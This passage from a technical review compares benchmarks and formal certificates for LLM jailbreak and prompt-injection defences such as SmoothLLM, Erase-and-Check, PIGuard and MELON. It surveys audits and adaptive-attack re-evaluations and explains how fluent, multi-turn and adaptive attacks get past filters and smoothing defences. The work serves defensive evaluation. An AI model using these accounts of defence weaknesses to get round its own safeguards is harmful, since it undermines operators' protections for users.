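Here $n$ is the number of defences and $d_i$ is the difference between the two ranks of defence $i$. The value of $\rho$ ranges from −1 for exactly opposite rankings to 1 for identical ones. On the two Vicuna models, TeleAI-Safety and the guardrail study rank the six defences in the same order except that SmoothLLM and Gradient Cuff swap places, which gives $\rho=0.94$. Only six of the 720 possible orders would agree at least this well.

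The agreement is weaker when the model changes. The coefficient falls to 0.49 between Vicuna-7B in TeleAI-Safety and Llama-3-8B in the guardrail study, and it is only 0.71 between the two models even within the guardrail study. For these six defences, the choice of model affected the ranking more than the choice of benchmark did. However, six defences is a small sample, and the last three in TeleAI-Safety are within about one percentage point of each other.

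The perplexity filter's strengths and weaknesses were also consistent across the benchmarks. On the Vicuna models, it reduced GCG's ASR from between 58% and 89% to 3% in all three benchmarks, but did much less against most other attacks. It was less effective against GCG on Llama-3-8B, where it let through 62% of the GCG prompts and lowered the ASR only from 13% to 10%.

A few attacks worked against nearly every defence. X-Teaming, a multi-turn attack, succeeded on at least 85% of requests against 12 of the 13 guardrails on Llama-3-8B, and on at least 90% against all 13 on Vicuna-13B. In TeleAI-Safety, an attack called Past Tense had an ASR of 54% without a defence and between 35% and 54% with each of the 29 defences.

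SafeDecoding tied for 25th place out of 29 in TeleAI-Safety, with an ASR of 31.8%. It had also done poorly in the comparison by Zhao and colleagues, and the TeleAI-Safety result makes it less likely that the adapters they trained were the only reason. ICD came second in TeleAI-Safety but barely lowered the ASR on Qwen and Mistral in Zhao and colleagues' tests.

### Why SmoothLLM's results differ

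SmoothLLM ranks second of three in JailbreakBench and tenth of 29 in TeleAI-Safety. In the guardrail study, it ranks 11th of 13 on Vicuna-13B and last on Llama-3-8B. It lowers ASR by a relative 39% in JailbreakBench, 55% in TeleAI-Safety and 14% on Vicuna-13B in the guardrail study. On Llama-3-8B in the same study, it raises ASR by a relative 28%.

The negative result comes from one attack, ActorAttack, which also uses several turns. It succeeded on 22.7% of prompts with undefended Llama-3-8B and on 89.3% with SmoothLLM. Random changes to a prompt's characters are unlikely to make a model comply four times as often, and no other guardrail raised ActorAttack's ASR. On both models, SmoothLLM's ASR for this attack also exactly equals the share of prompts it let through, whereas the two figures clearly differ in most of its other results. The scoring may have counted every response that SmoothLLM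 let through as a success, although the published figures are not enough to confirm this.

Without ActorAttack, SmoothLLM has an average ASR of 23.0% on Llama-3-8B, slightly better than the undefended model's 23.8% and the perplexity filter's 24.0%. On Vicuna-13B, it rises from 11th to 9th. That is still a weak result, so a possible error in the ActorAttack column would explain only part of the disagreement.

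The benchmarks also ran different versions of SmoothLLM. In JailbreakBench, the classifier Llama Guard decides whether the response to each altered prompt is a jailbreak, while Wang and colleagues describe SmoothLLM as using keywords for this. The GCG results allow a fairly close comparison of the two versions, because both benchmarks used Vicuna-13B, the same 100 requests and the same main attack settings. SmoothLLM had an ASR of 4% in JailbreakBench and 14% in the guardrail study. An unpaired test gives a p-value of about 0.01, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference. The benchmarks also used different judges, but the perplexity filter had an ASR of 3% in both.

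The choice of attacks can also affect how defences rank. SmoothLLM was designed for attacks like GCG, which add a fragile string of characters to a request. GCG is one of four attacks in JailbreakBench, one of nine in the guardrail study and one of 19 in TeleAI-Safety. Each benchmark's average weights every attack equally, so adding several similar attacks can change the ranking even if no defence gets better or worse.

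Results for paraphrasing also conflict. It was one of the two strongest defences in PandaGuard but tied for 20th in TeleAI-Safety, with an ASR of 27.5%. This may be partly because PandaGuard averages over many models, while TeleAI-Safety tested defences on only one. The model that does the rewording may also matter. PandaGuard used Llama-3.1-8B, which may sometimes refuse to reword a harmful request, in which case paraphrasing would work partly as a filter.

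### Counting over-refusal, delay and memory

Wang and colleagues add three measures of what a guardrail costs. The false positive rate is the share of harmless requests that the guardrail wrongly flags or blocks. It measures the over-refusal that the guardrail adds, but leaves out requests that the model would have refused anyway. The other two are differences between the model with and without the guardrail:

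$$\text{extra delay}=T_{\text{guardrail + model}}-T_{\text{model}},\qquad \text{extra memory}=M_{\text{guardrail + model}}-M_{\text{model}}.$$

Here $T$ is the average response time and $M$ is the peak GPU memory use. Extra delay can be negative when a filter blocks a prompt before the model starts writing a long response.

Wang and colleagues measured false positives with 805 ordinary instructions and 1,000 prompts from OR-Bench, a collection of harmless requests that look dangerous. One version of SelfDefend, which uses a second language model to find harmful parts of the prompt, blocked 22.1% of the OR-Bench prompts. WildGuard, a classifier for prompts and responses, blocked more than 10% when given only the prompt and less than 5% when also given the response, although checking both was slower.

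They also record the pass rate, the share of attacks that the guardrail fails to flag, to separate the guardrail's effect from the model's own refusals. Prompt Guard missed about 60% of attacks on both models, but the ASR was 16.3% on Llama-3-8B and 34.3% on Vicuna-13B because Llama refused more of the prompts that got through. For most of the guardrails that check only prompts, the pass rates on the two models differed by at most about one percentage point.

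For an overall ranking, Wang and colleagues convert each measure $x$ to a score

$$s=1-\frac{x-x_{\min}}{x_{\max}-x_{\min}},$$

so that the best guardrail gets 1 and the worst gets 0, and then average the five scores. The table shows seven of the 13 guardrails on Llama-3-8B. "Prompt" and "response" indicate what the guardrail checks before it decides.

| Guardrail | Rank by ASR | ASR score | Pass-rate score | Delay score | Memory score | False-positive score | Overall rank |
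|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard | 8 | 0.83 | 0.44 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.89 | 1 |
| Llama Guard (response) | 10 | 0.46 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.71 | 0.95 | 2 |
| SelfDefend (intent) | 5 | 0.91 | 0.73 | 0.97 | 0.73 | 0.61 | 3 |
| WildGuard (response) | 6 | 0.86 | 0.98 | 0.74 | 0.41 | 0.91 | 4 |
| GuardReasoner (response) | 2 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.91 | 11 |
| SmoothLLM | 13 | 0.00 | 0.57 | 0.82 | 0.99 | 0.49 | 12 |
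| GuardReasoner (prompt) | 1 | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.18 | 0.00 | 0.56 | 13 |

GuardReasoner's prompt version falls from first to last, while Prompt Guard rises from eighth to first. But an operator with plenty of computing power might care only about ASR and false positives, and averaging just those two scores puts GuardReasoner's response version first and Prompt Guard third.

The scoring method also lets one guardrail's result affect the ranking of others. SmoothLLM has the highest ASR by a wide margin, which makes the differences between the other guardrails look small. Without SmoothLLM, Llama Guard's ASR score would fall from 0.46 to about 0.13, moving it from second place overall to fourth. SmoothLLM's average depends heavily on the doubtful ActorAttack result, so a possible scoring error for one defence may have changed the positions of several others. Readers should therefore check the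 separate measures before relying on an overall rank.

A defence's measured overhead also depends on the unit used. In the guardrail study, SmoothLLM adds little delay and almost no memory. Shen and colleagues count tokens, and give SmoothLLM as an example of a defence that uses up to five times as many as the undefended model, although the work they cite there is on Semantic SmoothLLM. Both results can be right, because a server can save time by processing several copies of a prompt in parallel, but somebody still has to pay for the extra tokens.

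A defence can also make responses worse without refusing anything, and a test that counts only blocked requests would miss this. For ordinary instructions, Shen and colleagues measured how often a judge preferred the defended model's answers, and found that some defences reduced quality by up to 25%. Self-Defense, in which a model checks its own response, lowered the ASR considerably but also notably reduced quality. The perplexity filter preserved quality but gave weaker protection. Paraphrasing balanced protection, quality and overhead better than either.

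### Limits of the benchmarks

Most of the attacks are not adapted to the defence. In the guardrail study, three of the nine use the same prompts every time, and another three adapt their prompts to the model but not to the guardrail. The remaining three, TAP, LLM-Fuzzer and X-Teaming, search for prompts that work against the guarded system, but they are general methods that were not designed for a particular guardrail.

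Attacks that search again for each defence also add random variation. On Vicuna-13B, the perplexity filter let through every TAP prompt, so it should have made almost no difference, but the ASR was 53% without the filter and 83% with it. Most likely, TAP found better prompts on its second run, or something else changed between the runs. A 30-point difference in one attack changes an average over nine attacks by more than three points, which is larger than many gaps between neighbouring guardrails.

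These benchmarks usually test each defence with a single group of settings. Wang and colleagues set the perplexity filter's threshold at the highest value found among JailbreakBench's plain harmful requests. A lower threshold might have stopped more of the GCG prompts on Llama-3-8B, but it would also have blocked more harmless requests. Shen and colleagues used the same helper model for every defence that needed one, which makes the comparison more even but may disadvantage a defence designed for a stronger helper.

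Benchmark developers have to integrate dozens of methods they did not invent, and mistakes are hard to avoid. The text of *TeleAI-Safety* gives an ASR of 33% for the perplexity filter against an attack called Morpheus, but that figure comes from the next column of the table, and the correct entry is 55%. The undefended rates for Vicuna-7B match the average across 19 judges, but the section on defences does not name the judge used for its results. For PAIR, the 19 judges' results ranged from 2% to 98%. If a different judge scored the defended results, the ranking of the defences could still be correct, but subtracting their rates from the undefended ones would misstate how much each defence helps.

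Developers may also have an interest in the outcome. Several of the guardrail study's authors created SelfDefend, whose two versions came third and eighth overall. There is no sign that they favoured it, and they report its high false positive rate, but they knew its settings better than those of the other guardrails.

A large benchmark can be out of date by the time it is published. TeleAI-Safety tested attacks on GPT-5, released in 2025, but ran all 29 defences on Vicuna-7B, from 2023. PandaGuard and Security Cube include newer models, such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but none from 2026. Repeating a full benchmark for each new model takes a lot of compute. PandaGuard's experiments processed about three billion tokens.

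## Formal guarantees and audits of their assumptions

A benchmark measures how a defence performed against the attacks tested. Some defences also come with a certificate, which is meant to cover untested attacks as well. The certificate's value depends on how often real attacks meet its conditions. SmoothLLM is a good example because other researchers have revised its certificate and tested its conditions.

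### How SmoothLLM works

SmoothLLM handles a prompt in four steps:

1. It makes $N$ copies of the prompt.
2. It changes a fixed share of the characters in each copy at random, for example by replacing 10% of them.
3. The model answers every copy, and a judge decides whether each response is a jailbreak.
4. If more than half of the responses are jailbreaks, SmoothLLM returns one of them. Otherwise it returns one of the harmless responses.

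In *SmoothLLM*, Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023) based this design on a weakness of the GCG attack, which adds a string of characters (a suffix) to the end of a harmful request. They found that the suffix usually stops working when a few of its characters change. SmoothLLM lowered GCG's ASR from 98% on Vicuna and about 51% on Llama-2 to under 1% on both. It also kept the ASR under 1% on five commercial models attacked with suffixes optimised on Vicuna.

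That claim concerns one type of attack. Against PAIR, which rewrites the request in fluent language, SmoothLLM only halved the ASR on Vicuna and GPT-4, so its middling ranks in the benchmarks above do not contradict the original result.

### The certificate

Let $\alpha$ be the chance that the model's response to one altered copy is not a jailbreak. If the copies are altered independently, the number of harmless responses follows a binomial distribution. SmoothLLM stops the attack when at least half of the $N$ responses are harmless, so the chance that it does so is

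$$\mathrm{DSP}=\sum_{N/2\,\le\, j\,\le\, N}\frac{N!}{j!\,(N-j)!}\;\alpha^{j}\,(1-\alpha)^{N-j}.$$

Here $j$ is the number of harmless responses, and DSP is Robey and colleagues' term for the defence success probability. With ten copies, the DSP is about 0.83 for $\alpha=0.6$ and about 0.37 for $\alpha=0.4$. Voting over ten copies therefore does better than a single altered copy when $\alpha$ is above about 0.42, and worse when it is below. This threshold is less than one half because a five–five tie counts as a success for the defence.

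The formula is only useful if $\alpha$ is known. To calculate it, Robey and colleagues assume that the suffix is $k$-unstable, meaning that the attack fails if at least $k$ of the suffix's characters change and succeeds if fewer do. Suppose that SmoothLLM changes $M$ characters in a prompt of $m$ characters, of which $m_S$ belong to the suffix. The chance that exactly $i$ of the chosen characters lie in the suffix is

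$$P_i=\frac{\binom{m_S}{i}\binom{m-m_S}{M-i}}{\binom{m}{M}}.$$

Summing $P_i$ over all $i \ge k$ gives $\alpha$, apart from a small correction for random replacements that leave a character unchanged.

The table below applies this to the average GCG prompt for Llama-2 in Robey and colleagues' tests, which had 168 characters, 95 of them in the suffix. SmoothLLM uses ten copies of the prompt and replaces 10% of the characters in each, or 16 characters. On average, about nine of these lie in the suffix.

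| Changes needed to break the attack ($k$) | $\alpha$ | Chance that SmoothLLM stops the attack |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.99 | over 99.9% |
| 8 | 0.78 | 99% |
| 10 | 0.39 | 34% |
| 12 | 0.09 | 0.1% |
| 17 or more | 0 | 0% |

If an attack survives four more character changes, the certified success rate can fall from 99% to almost zero. An operator can measure $k$ for known suffixes but cannot know it for a new attack. Fluent jailbreaks may have no suffix, and replacing 16 characters will seldom change their meaning.

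The definition of $k$-unstable also covers only prompts that already jailbreak the undefended model, so the certificate does not rule out that a failed attack could succeed after its characters are changed.

### A more realistic condition

Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, tested whether the ASR drops to zero after a certain number of changes. On Llama-2 and Vicuna, it fell gradually instead. For GCG on Llama-2, they fitted the curve

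$$\mathrm{ASR}(k)\approx 0.292\,e^{-0.376k}+0.013,$$

which levels off at 1.3% however many characters change. PAIR's ASR fell more slowly and levelled off higher.

They therefore propose a weaker condition, called $(k,\varepsilon)$-unstable. Once at least $k$ characters of the suffix have changed, the attack may still succeed, but with a probability of no more than $\varepsilon$. This gives a lower bound:

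$$\alpha\ \ge\ (1-\varepsilon)\sum_{i\ge k}P_i.$$

In Kumarappan and Mehrotra's worked example, an organisation wants SmoothLLM to stop at least 95% of GCG attacks on Llama-2 and sets $\varepsilon$ at 0.05. The fitted curve falls below 5% after six changes, so $k=6$. For a prompt of 240 characters with a suffix of 100, and 24 changes per copy, the bound gives an $\alpha$ of at least 0.93. They recommend ten copies, but by their formula three would stop 98.6% of attacks.

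A more serious problem is that the formula needs an $\varepsilon$ that holds for each suffix, while the fitted curve averages over many. Suppose that 10% of altered copies still jailbreak the model. If every prompt had the same 10% chance, a vote over ten copies would let through about 0.01% of attacks. But if one prompt in ten jailbreaks the model after every alteration and the others never do, SmoothLLM will let through 10% of attacks, however many copies it makes.

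Averaging also weakens the evidence against the original condition. If every suffix were strictly $k$-unstable but $k$ varied between suffixes, the average ASR would still fall gradually. The curve shows that no single $k$ fits every suffix, but it is weaker evidence about whether each suffix has a sharp threshold.

The new condition is more believable than the old one because researchers can estimate it from data, but it covers less. Kumarappan and Mehrotra fitted a separate curve for each combination of model, attack and alteration method, using only 7-billion-parameter models, and they advise operators to refit it for the threat they face. The result is closer to a prediction about known attacks than a guarantee against new ones.

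A later proposal has a similar weakness. Lin, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing*, alter each copy as SmoothLLM does, then rewrite it as ordinary text before the model answers. Their theorem says that a vote stops an attack with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$ if

$$\alpha\ \ge\ \frac12+\sqrt{\frac{1}{2N}\ln\frac1\varepsilon}.$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the chance that the whole defence fails. With ten copies and a target of 95%, the bound requires $\alpha$ to be at least 0.89. Lin and colleagues call the bound tight, but the exact binomial sum reaches 95% when $\alpha$ is about 0.70.

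The theorem gives a minimum value for $\alpha$ but does not show that any attack meets it. Lin and colleagues connect $\alpha$ with the amount of alteration by assuming that each extra change raises $\alpha$ by at least a fixed amount. They call this amount a Lipschitz constant, but a Lipschitz constant limits how fast a quantity can change and does not guarantee that it rises. In their own tests, the better version of the "guaranteed" defence had an ASR of 38% on Vicuna against AutoDAN-Turbo, an automated attack that writes fluent prompts. This does not contradict the theorem, because $\alpha$ was presumably too low for many of those prompts.

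### Erase-and-Check's guarantee

Erase-and-Check, described in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023), has a simpler guarantee. The defence removes one token from the end of the prompt, then two, and so on up to a limit $d$. A safety filter checks the full prompt and every shortened version. If it flags any of them, the defence blocks the prompt.

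Suppose that an attacker adds a suffix $s$ of at most $d$ tokens to a harmful request $P$. One of the shortened versions is then exactly $P$. If the filter would flag $P$ on its own, the defence must block the attacked prompt too:

$$\Pr[\text{defence blocks }P+s]\ \ge\ \Pr[\text{filter flags }P].$$

The guarantee holds for any suffix within the limit, whatever algorithm produced it. The certified detection rate is therefore the filter's detection rate on plain harmful requests, which researchers can measure without running an attack. With Llama 2 as the filter, this rate was 92% on the 520 requests in AdvBench. A small trained classifier reached 100% on 120 of those requests, but Kumar and colleagues had used the other 400 to train and tune it. The classifier might do worse on requests written in a different style.

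The guarantee does not cover harmless prompts, so Kumar and colleagues tested those separately. With Llama 2 as the filter and up to 20 tokens erased, the defence let 97% of them through. The defence can also protect against tokens added elsewhere in the prompt, but this is slow. When the attacker could scatter tokens anywhere, checking every way of removing up to six took 28 seconds per prompt, even with the small classifier.

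Both certificates concern attacks that add something removable or fragile to a request. They therefore do not cover a role-play scenario that spreads the harmful intent through the whole prompt.

### An audit of six defences

*Breaking the Assumptions*, an audit from August 2026, tested attacks of this kind. The auditors gathered a static set of 100 fluent jailbreak prompts from more than 40 public sources and ran them against six open models with 14 to 35 billion parameters. Llama Guard 3 judged the responses, and three people checked some of its labels.

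For each defence, the auditors identified an assumption about attacks and asked whether fluent prompts could satisfy it. They then predicted what the data would look like if the assumption failed. They report finalising these predictions before looking at the results. A dated public copy of the predictions would let readers confirm this.

| Defence | Assumption | Prediction if it fails | Reported result |
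|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothLLM | The attack depends on a fragile suffix | ASR no lower than without a defence | Mean ASR of 15.17%, against 13.33% undefended |
| Erase-and-Check | Removing a suffix exposes the harmful request | Same ASR however much is erased | 13.16% at all three depths |
| Self-Denoised Smoothing | Masking words and having the model refill them removes the attack | Results follow the model's own behaviour, with added noise | Mean ASR of 10.66% |
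| Semantic Smoothing | Rewording breaks the attack but keeps the meaning | ASR no lower than without a defence | Mean ASR of 16.00% |
| Perplexity filter | Attacks are improbable text | Almost no detections | No detections in 3,000 records |
| Conversation monitor | Harmfulness scores rise during an attack | Few or late alarms | Alarms on 12% of successful attacks |

Such predictions are better than explaining failures afterwards, but some could have been proved wrong more easily than others. The prediction for the perplexity filter would have failed if the filter had caught many attacks. The prediction that "results follow the model, with added noise" allows the ASR to rise or fall. Under Self-Denoised Smoothing, the ASR fell by 28 points on Granite 4.1 and rose by 12 on Phi-4, and the auditors count both results as support.

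They also did not measure $\alpha$ directly, but inferred from the unchanged ASR that it must be close to zero. SmoothLLM produces ten responses to every prompt, so measuring the share of harmless ones would have tested the certificate's condition more directly.

### Models too safe to show a defence's effect

Without a defence, four of the six models had an attack success rate of 0%, so a defence could only leave their rate unchanged or raise it. All 80 successful attacks without a defence were against the other two models, Phi-4 and Granite, and the comparison changes when these two are analysed separately.

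| Defence | Phi-4 | Granite 4.1 | Mean of these two | Mean of the other four | Mean of all six |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended model | 24% | 56% | 40.0% | 0.0% | 13.3% |
| SmoothLLM | 38% | 49% | 43.5% | 1.0% | 15.2% |
| Erase-and-Check | 20% | 43% | 31.5% | 4.0% | 13.2% |
| Self-Denoised Smoothing | 36% | 28% | 32.0% | 0.0% | 10.7% |
| Semantic Smoothing | 32% | 62.5% | 47.3% | 0.4% | 16.0% |
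| Perplexity filter | 11% | 52% | 31.5% | 1.6% | 11.5% |

On the two models where Erase-and-Check could help, the mean ASR was 8.5 points lower with it than without a defence. This difference might be due to chance, since an unpaired test gives a p-value of about 0.08. Averaging over all six models hides the difference, because the mean change is then only −0.17 points and the defence seems to have had no effect.

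Tests on the four resistant models can show whether a defence makes a safe model less safe, but not how much protection it adds. The auditors' advice to prefer a strongly aligned model to a weak one with a defence is reasonable for these prompts. But the evidence about protection comes from only two models, so it does not establish that the defences are ineffective in general.

### An inactive filter as a measure of noise

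The perplexity filter provides an accidental check on the audit. The auditors report that its detector never fired, so every prompt should have reached the model unchanged. Yet with the filter, the ASR fell from 24% to 11% on Phi-4 and rose from 0% to 5% on Gemma 4. If the detector never fired, the filter cannot have caused these differences.

Besides the detections, the audit mentions that a "token-ratio heuristic" filtered 803 of the 3,000 records without any signal above the threshold. If those prompts never reached the model, the filter was active after all, and blocking could partly explain the fall on Phi-4. It is unclear how this fits with the claim that every successful jailbreak passed and the detector gave no signal.

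The audit found 25 successful attacks on Gemma in 500 records with the filter, and none in 100 without it. Blocking cannot explain this rise, because a filter either stops a prompt or passes it on. The attack success rate on DeepSeek-R1 also rose with the filter, from 0% to 1.2%.

Erase-and-Check should also be unable to create a jailbreak, but DeepSeek's ASR rose from 0% to 11% with the defence, and Gemma's rose from 0% to 4%. An unpaired test of the DeepSeek result gives a p-value below 0.001, so ordinary variation between runs is unlikely to explain it. Something else may have changed, such as the sampling settings, the judge's input or the text that reached the model. For example, the model may have answered shortened versions of the prompts.

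These unexplained changes are nearly as large as the audit's most prominent result, a 14-point rise on Phi-4 under SmoothLLM. The auditors call this rise the largest effect in the study, although Granite's 28-point fall under Self-Denoised Smoothing is twice as large. They suggest that random characters weaken the refusals of a model already close to complying, and predict that more alteration would weaken them further.

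That is possible, but the rise could also come from whatever raised DeepSeek's ASR under Erase-and-Check, or from the judge. Robey and colleagues found that models' responses to heavily altered prompts often state that the question makes no sense, and that several judges classify such responses as jailbreaks. Reading the 38 responses that Llama Guard 3 flagged would help distinguish these explanations.

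An inactive filter normally leaves the ASR unchanged, as Lin and colleagues' results show. They prepared prompts on undefended models and then replayed them with a perplexity filter in place. The ASR did not change in six of the eight combinations of a fluent attack and a model. It fell by two points in the seventh and by 14 points in the eighth.

Evaluators could use this idea deliberately by including a filter with a threshold so high that it never blocks anything. Any difference between its ASR and the undefended model's would measure noise in the experiment. For real filters, they can avoid much of this noise by generating each undefended response once and checking which ones the filter would have blocked.

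### Whether the audit tested the published defences

In its account of Erase-and-Check, the audit describes 283 of the 1,800 records as "all-unsafe", meaning that every shortened version was unsafe, and counts 91 successful jailbreaks among these records as misses. But under Kumar and colleagues' rule, the defence blocks a prompt if the filter flags any version. If "unsafe" means that the filter flagged the text, the defence should have blocked all 91.

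That would lower Erase-and-Check's mean ASR from 13.2% to about 8.1%, the lowest of the five defences against single prompts. The word may instead describe the model's responses to the shortened prompts, in which case the audit did not test the filter's decisions as the guarantee requires. Either way, the audit's finding that the defence fails needs checking against the published records.

The conversation monitor is further from a test of the original design. The method checks the whole conversation after each turn and decides whether to stop it. According to the auditors, the original paper does not specify how to combine the evidence from successive turns, so they supplied a rule called CUSUM. It keeps a running total:

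$$G_i=\max(0,\ G_{i-1}+\ell_i),\qquad G_0=0.$$

Here $\ell_i$ is positive when turn $i$ looks more like part of an attack than ordinary conversation, and negative when the opposite is true. The monitor raises an alarm once $G_i$ reaches a threshold. A known theorem shows that, for a given false-alarm rate, this rule detects a change about as quickly as possible in the worst case. But the theorem requires the scores to rise on average once the attack begins.

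The auditors' attacks spread a request over four harmless-looking turns, so the monitor's scores may never have risen. The monitor flagged 12.1% of the conversations that ended in a jailbreak and 15.1% of those that did not. The original paper reports a defence success rate of 93% on its own benchmark. The gap may come from less conspicuous attacks, as the auditors argue, but it may also come from their rule or scoring. A keyword scorer judged half of the conversations and a language model judged the other half, and the audit pools the results.

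The monitor's ASR of 42.1% also lacks a proper baseline, because the undefended figure of 13.33% comes from single prompts. The 42.1% includes 306 successful attacks that the monitor flagged. If each alarm had ended the conversation in time, the ASR would have been 37.0%.

These problems do not overturn the audit's broader argument. In other experiments, SmoothLLM also did much worse against fluent attacks than against GCG. In Lin and colleagues' tests on Vicuna, it lowered GCG's ASR from 95.2% to 8.6% but PAIR's only from 98% to 52%. The audit is good evidence that operators can learn little about role-play prompts from certificates for suffix attacks. It is weaker evidence about which of the six defences is best or whether SmoothLLM makes models less safe.

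### What a certificate adds to a ranking

When its conditions hold, a certificate can support a claim that testing against a finite set of attacks cannot. If an operator is mainly worried about short, automatically generated suffixes, Erase-and-Check's guarantee is a good reason to prefer it to an uncertified filter with the same measured ASR. Its certified rate is a minimum, so the defence may detect more attacks than that.

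Certified figures from different defences are seldom comparable. Erase-and-Check's 92% is the share of harmful requests it detects, given a limit on the suffix's length. SmoothLLM's 99% in the example above is the chance of stopping one attack, given an assumption about how fragile that attack is. The two figures measure different things, and neither includes over-refusal. A certificate is also no reason to rank a defence higher against attacks outside the certificate's conditions, where only experiments can show how well the defence works.

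A certificate can still help researchers find mistakes in a comparison, because a failure within its conditions means that something in the test is wrong. In Lin and colleagues' table, Erase-and-Check lowered GCG's ASR to 0% on Vicuna and Llama-2, but only to 10.3% on Qwen2.5. The Vicuna result suggests that the filter flagged nearly all the harmful requests. If the Qwen2.5 test used the same requests and filter, and the suffixes were within the length limit, the defence should have blocked those prompts too. The settings may have differed, or the 10.3% may be a copying error, since Lin and colleagues report the same figure for a different defence against GCG on Qwen2.5.

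## Re-evaluations with attacks built for each defence

Few realistic attacks meet a certificate's conditions, so the best evidence about most defences comes from attempts to break them. In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations published a prominent example, *The Attacker Moves Second*.

Nasr and colleagues attacked 12 published defences using gradient-based search, reinforcement learning, automated search guided by a language model, and human red-teaming, in which people try to break a system with its owner's permission. They did not use all four methods on any one defence. They set no limit on computing power and checked successes by hand. More than 500 people took part in the red-teaming, which was a competition with $20,000 in prizes.

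Most of the tests used AgentDojo, a prompt-injection benchmark in which an AI agent does office tasks with tools. The attack success rate (ASR) in these tests is the share of scenarios in which the agent carries out the attacker's task.

| Defence | How it works | Applied | Original or static ASR | Adaptive ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks untrusted data | At inference | As low as 1% | Above 95% |
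| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the data | At inference | As low as 1% | Above 95% |
| RPO | Adds optimised text to the prompt | At inference | | 96–98% |
| Protect AI | Classifier that filters data | At inference | 15% | 90% |
| Prompt Guard | Classifier that filters data | At inference | 26% | 94% |
| Model Armor | Google's commercial filter | At inference | 28% | 90% |
| PIGuard | Classifier that filters data | At inference | 0% | 71% |
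| MELON | Runs the agent twice and compares its actions | At inference | 23% | 76%, or 95% with full knowledge of the defence |
| MetaSecAlign | Teaches the model to ignore instructions in data | In training | 2% | 96% |
| Circuit Breakers | Teaches the model to break off harmful output | In training | | 100% |

The figures for the four filters are for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and MELON's are for Llama-3.3-70B. The static figures come from AgentDojo, which does not cover the jailbreak defences RPO and Circuit Breakers.

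Reinforcement learning also broke the other two defences, StruQ and DataSentinel. StruQ is a training-time defence, while DataSentinel checks at inference time whether the data distracts a second model from a hidden test task. The original DataSentinel paper reported that the defence missed almost no attacks, but Nasr and colleagues' attacker redirected the protected model to the wrong task with over 80% accuracy, about as well as with no defence.

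### A refutation without a ranking

These results refute the original claims, most of which reported an ASR near zero. They do not show which defence is best. Nasr and colleagues state that their figures are not comparable across defences, because the models, benchmarks and attacks differed.

The AgentDojo results come closest to a comparison. For each defence, the automated search had up to 800 queries on each of 80 scenarios.

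| Defence | ASR, Gemini 2.5 Pro | ASR, GPT-5 Mini | ASR, Llama-3.3-70B | Ordinary tasks completed, Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended model | 100% | 75% | 100% | 74% |
| Spotlighting | 99% | 47% | 99% | 75% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 95% | 69% | 100% | 73% |
| Prompt Guard | 94% | 75% | 99% | 72% |
| Protect AI | 90% | 81% | 94% | 39% |
| Model Armor | 90% | 56% | 82% | 59% |
| MELON | 89% | 71% | 95% | 58% |
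| PIGuard | 71% | 49% | 61% | 39% |

PIGuard lowered the attack success rate by 29 percentage points on Gemini, but the agent completed only about half as many ordinary tasks. Some of PIGuard's protection may therefore have come from blocking harmless data along with the attacks.

Spotlighting cut the ASR on GPT-5 Mini from 75% to 47% without reducing the number of tasks completed. This drop (p < 0.001 in an unpaired test) is hard to reconcile with Nasr and colleagues' conclusion that prompt-based defences add no robustness. However, they ran the search only once per scenario and report that its results vary a lot between runs. They also expect a larger budget to break GPT-5 Mini whichever of these defences it uses, though that would presumably raise the undefended model's ASR too.

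Because the study tested the worst case, it does not show how often ordinary attackers would succeed. Nasr and colleagues acknowledge that filters still stop unsophisticated attacks. In their static test on Gemini, PIGuard lowered the attack success rate from 30% to 0%.

They also left out the type of defence most likely to withstand their attacks. Defences of this type, such as CaMeL, fix the agent's plan before it reads any untrusted data, so attacks on them are bound to fail in most of the scenarios. Nasr and colleagues point out, however, that this approach suits only some tasks and makes the agent noticeably less useful.

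### Human red-teaming as evidence

Nasr and colleagues compared the competition with the automated search in 29 scenarios. At least one participant succeeded in every scenario, while the search succeeded in 69%. That comparison treats all the participants as a single attacker and gives the search only one run. Of the three participants who attempted all 29 scenarios, the best succeeded in 75% and the other two did worse than the search.

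Human red-teaming provides good evidence that a defence can fail, but an open competition is a poor way to measure how much a defence helps. The competition included matched challenges with and without each defence. For the filters Prompt Guard and Protect AI, submissions succeeded at a higher rate with the filter in nine of 12 comparisons. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, 9.3% of submissions succeeded without Prompt Guard and 23.8% succeeded with it.

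The filters cannot have caused this. More likely, the people who attempted the defended challenges were more skilled, or they resubmitted prompts that had already worked. Randomly assigning participants to the defended or undefended version, and giving each the same number of attempts, would remove much of this problem.

### Later tests of the same defences

*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) retested seven of the 12 defences. It ran the same six adaptive attacks against each defence, on 40 AgentDojo cases chosen because the undefended model was vulnerable in them. The static tests used 420 cases. The table shows the average attack success rate (ASR) over the attacks.

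| Defence | Static, Qwen3-4B | Adaptive, Qwen3-4B | Static, Llama-3.1-8B | Adaptive, Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended model | 33.3% | 32.1% | 13.5% | 14.2% |
| PIGuard | 3.3% | 33.8% | 2.5% | 18.8% |
| MetaSecAlign | 3.5% | 12.5% | 2.7% | 5.0% |
| MELON | 3.9% | 20.8% | 4.5% | 14.6% |
| Prompt Guard | 10.3% | 27.9% | 4.6% | 13.8% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 17.1% | 16.3% | 6.6% | 7.1% |
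| DataSentinel | 23.4% | 27.9% | 11.9% | 16.7% |
| Spotlighting | 29.1% | 28.3% | 11.0% | 12.5% |

The ranking of the seven defences under static attacks hardly predicts their ranking under adaptive attacks. The Spearman correlation between the two rankings is about 0.1 on Qwen and slightly below zero on Llama. Most of the disagreement comes from PIGuard, which ranks first in both static tests and last in both adaptive ones. Without PIGuard, the correlation rises to about 0.8 on Qwen and 0.5 on Llama.

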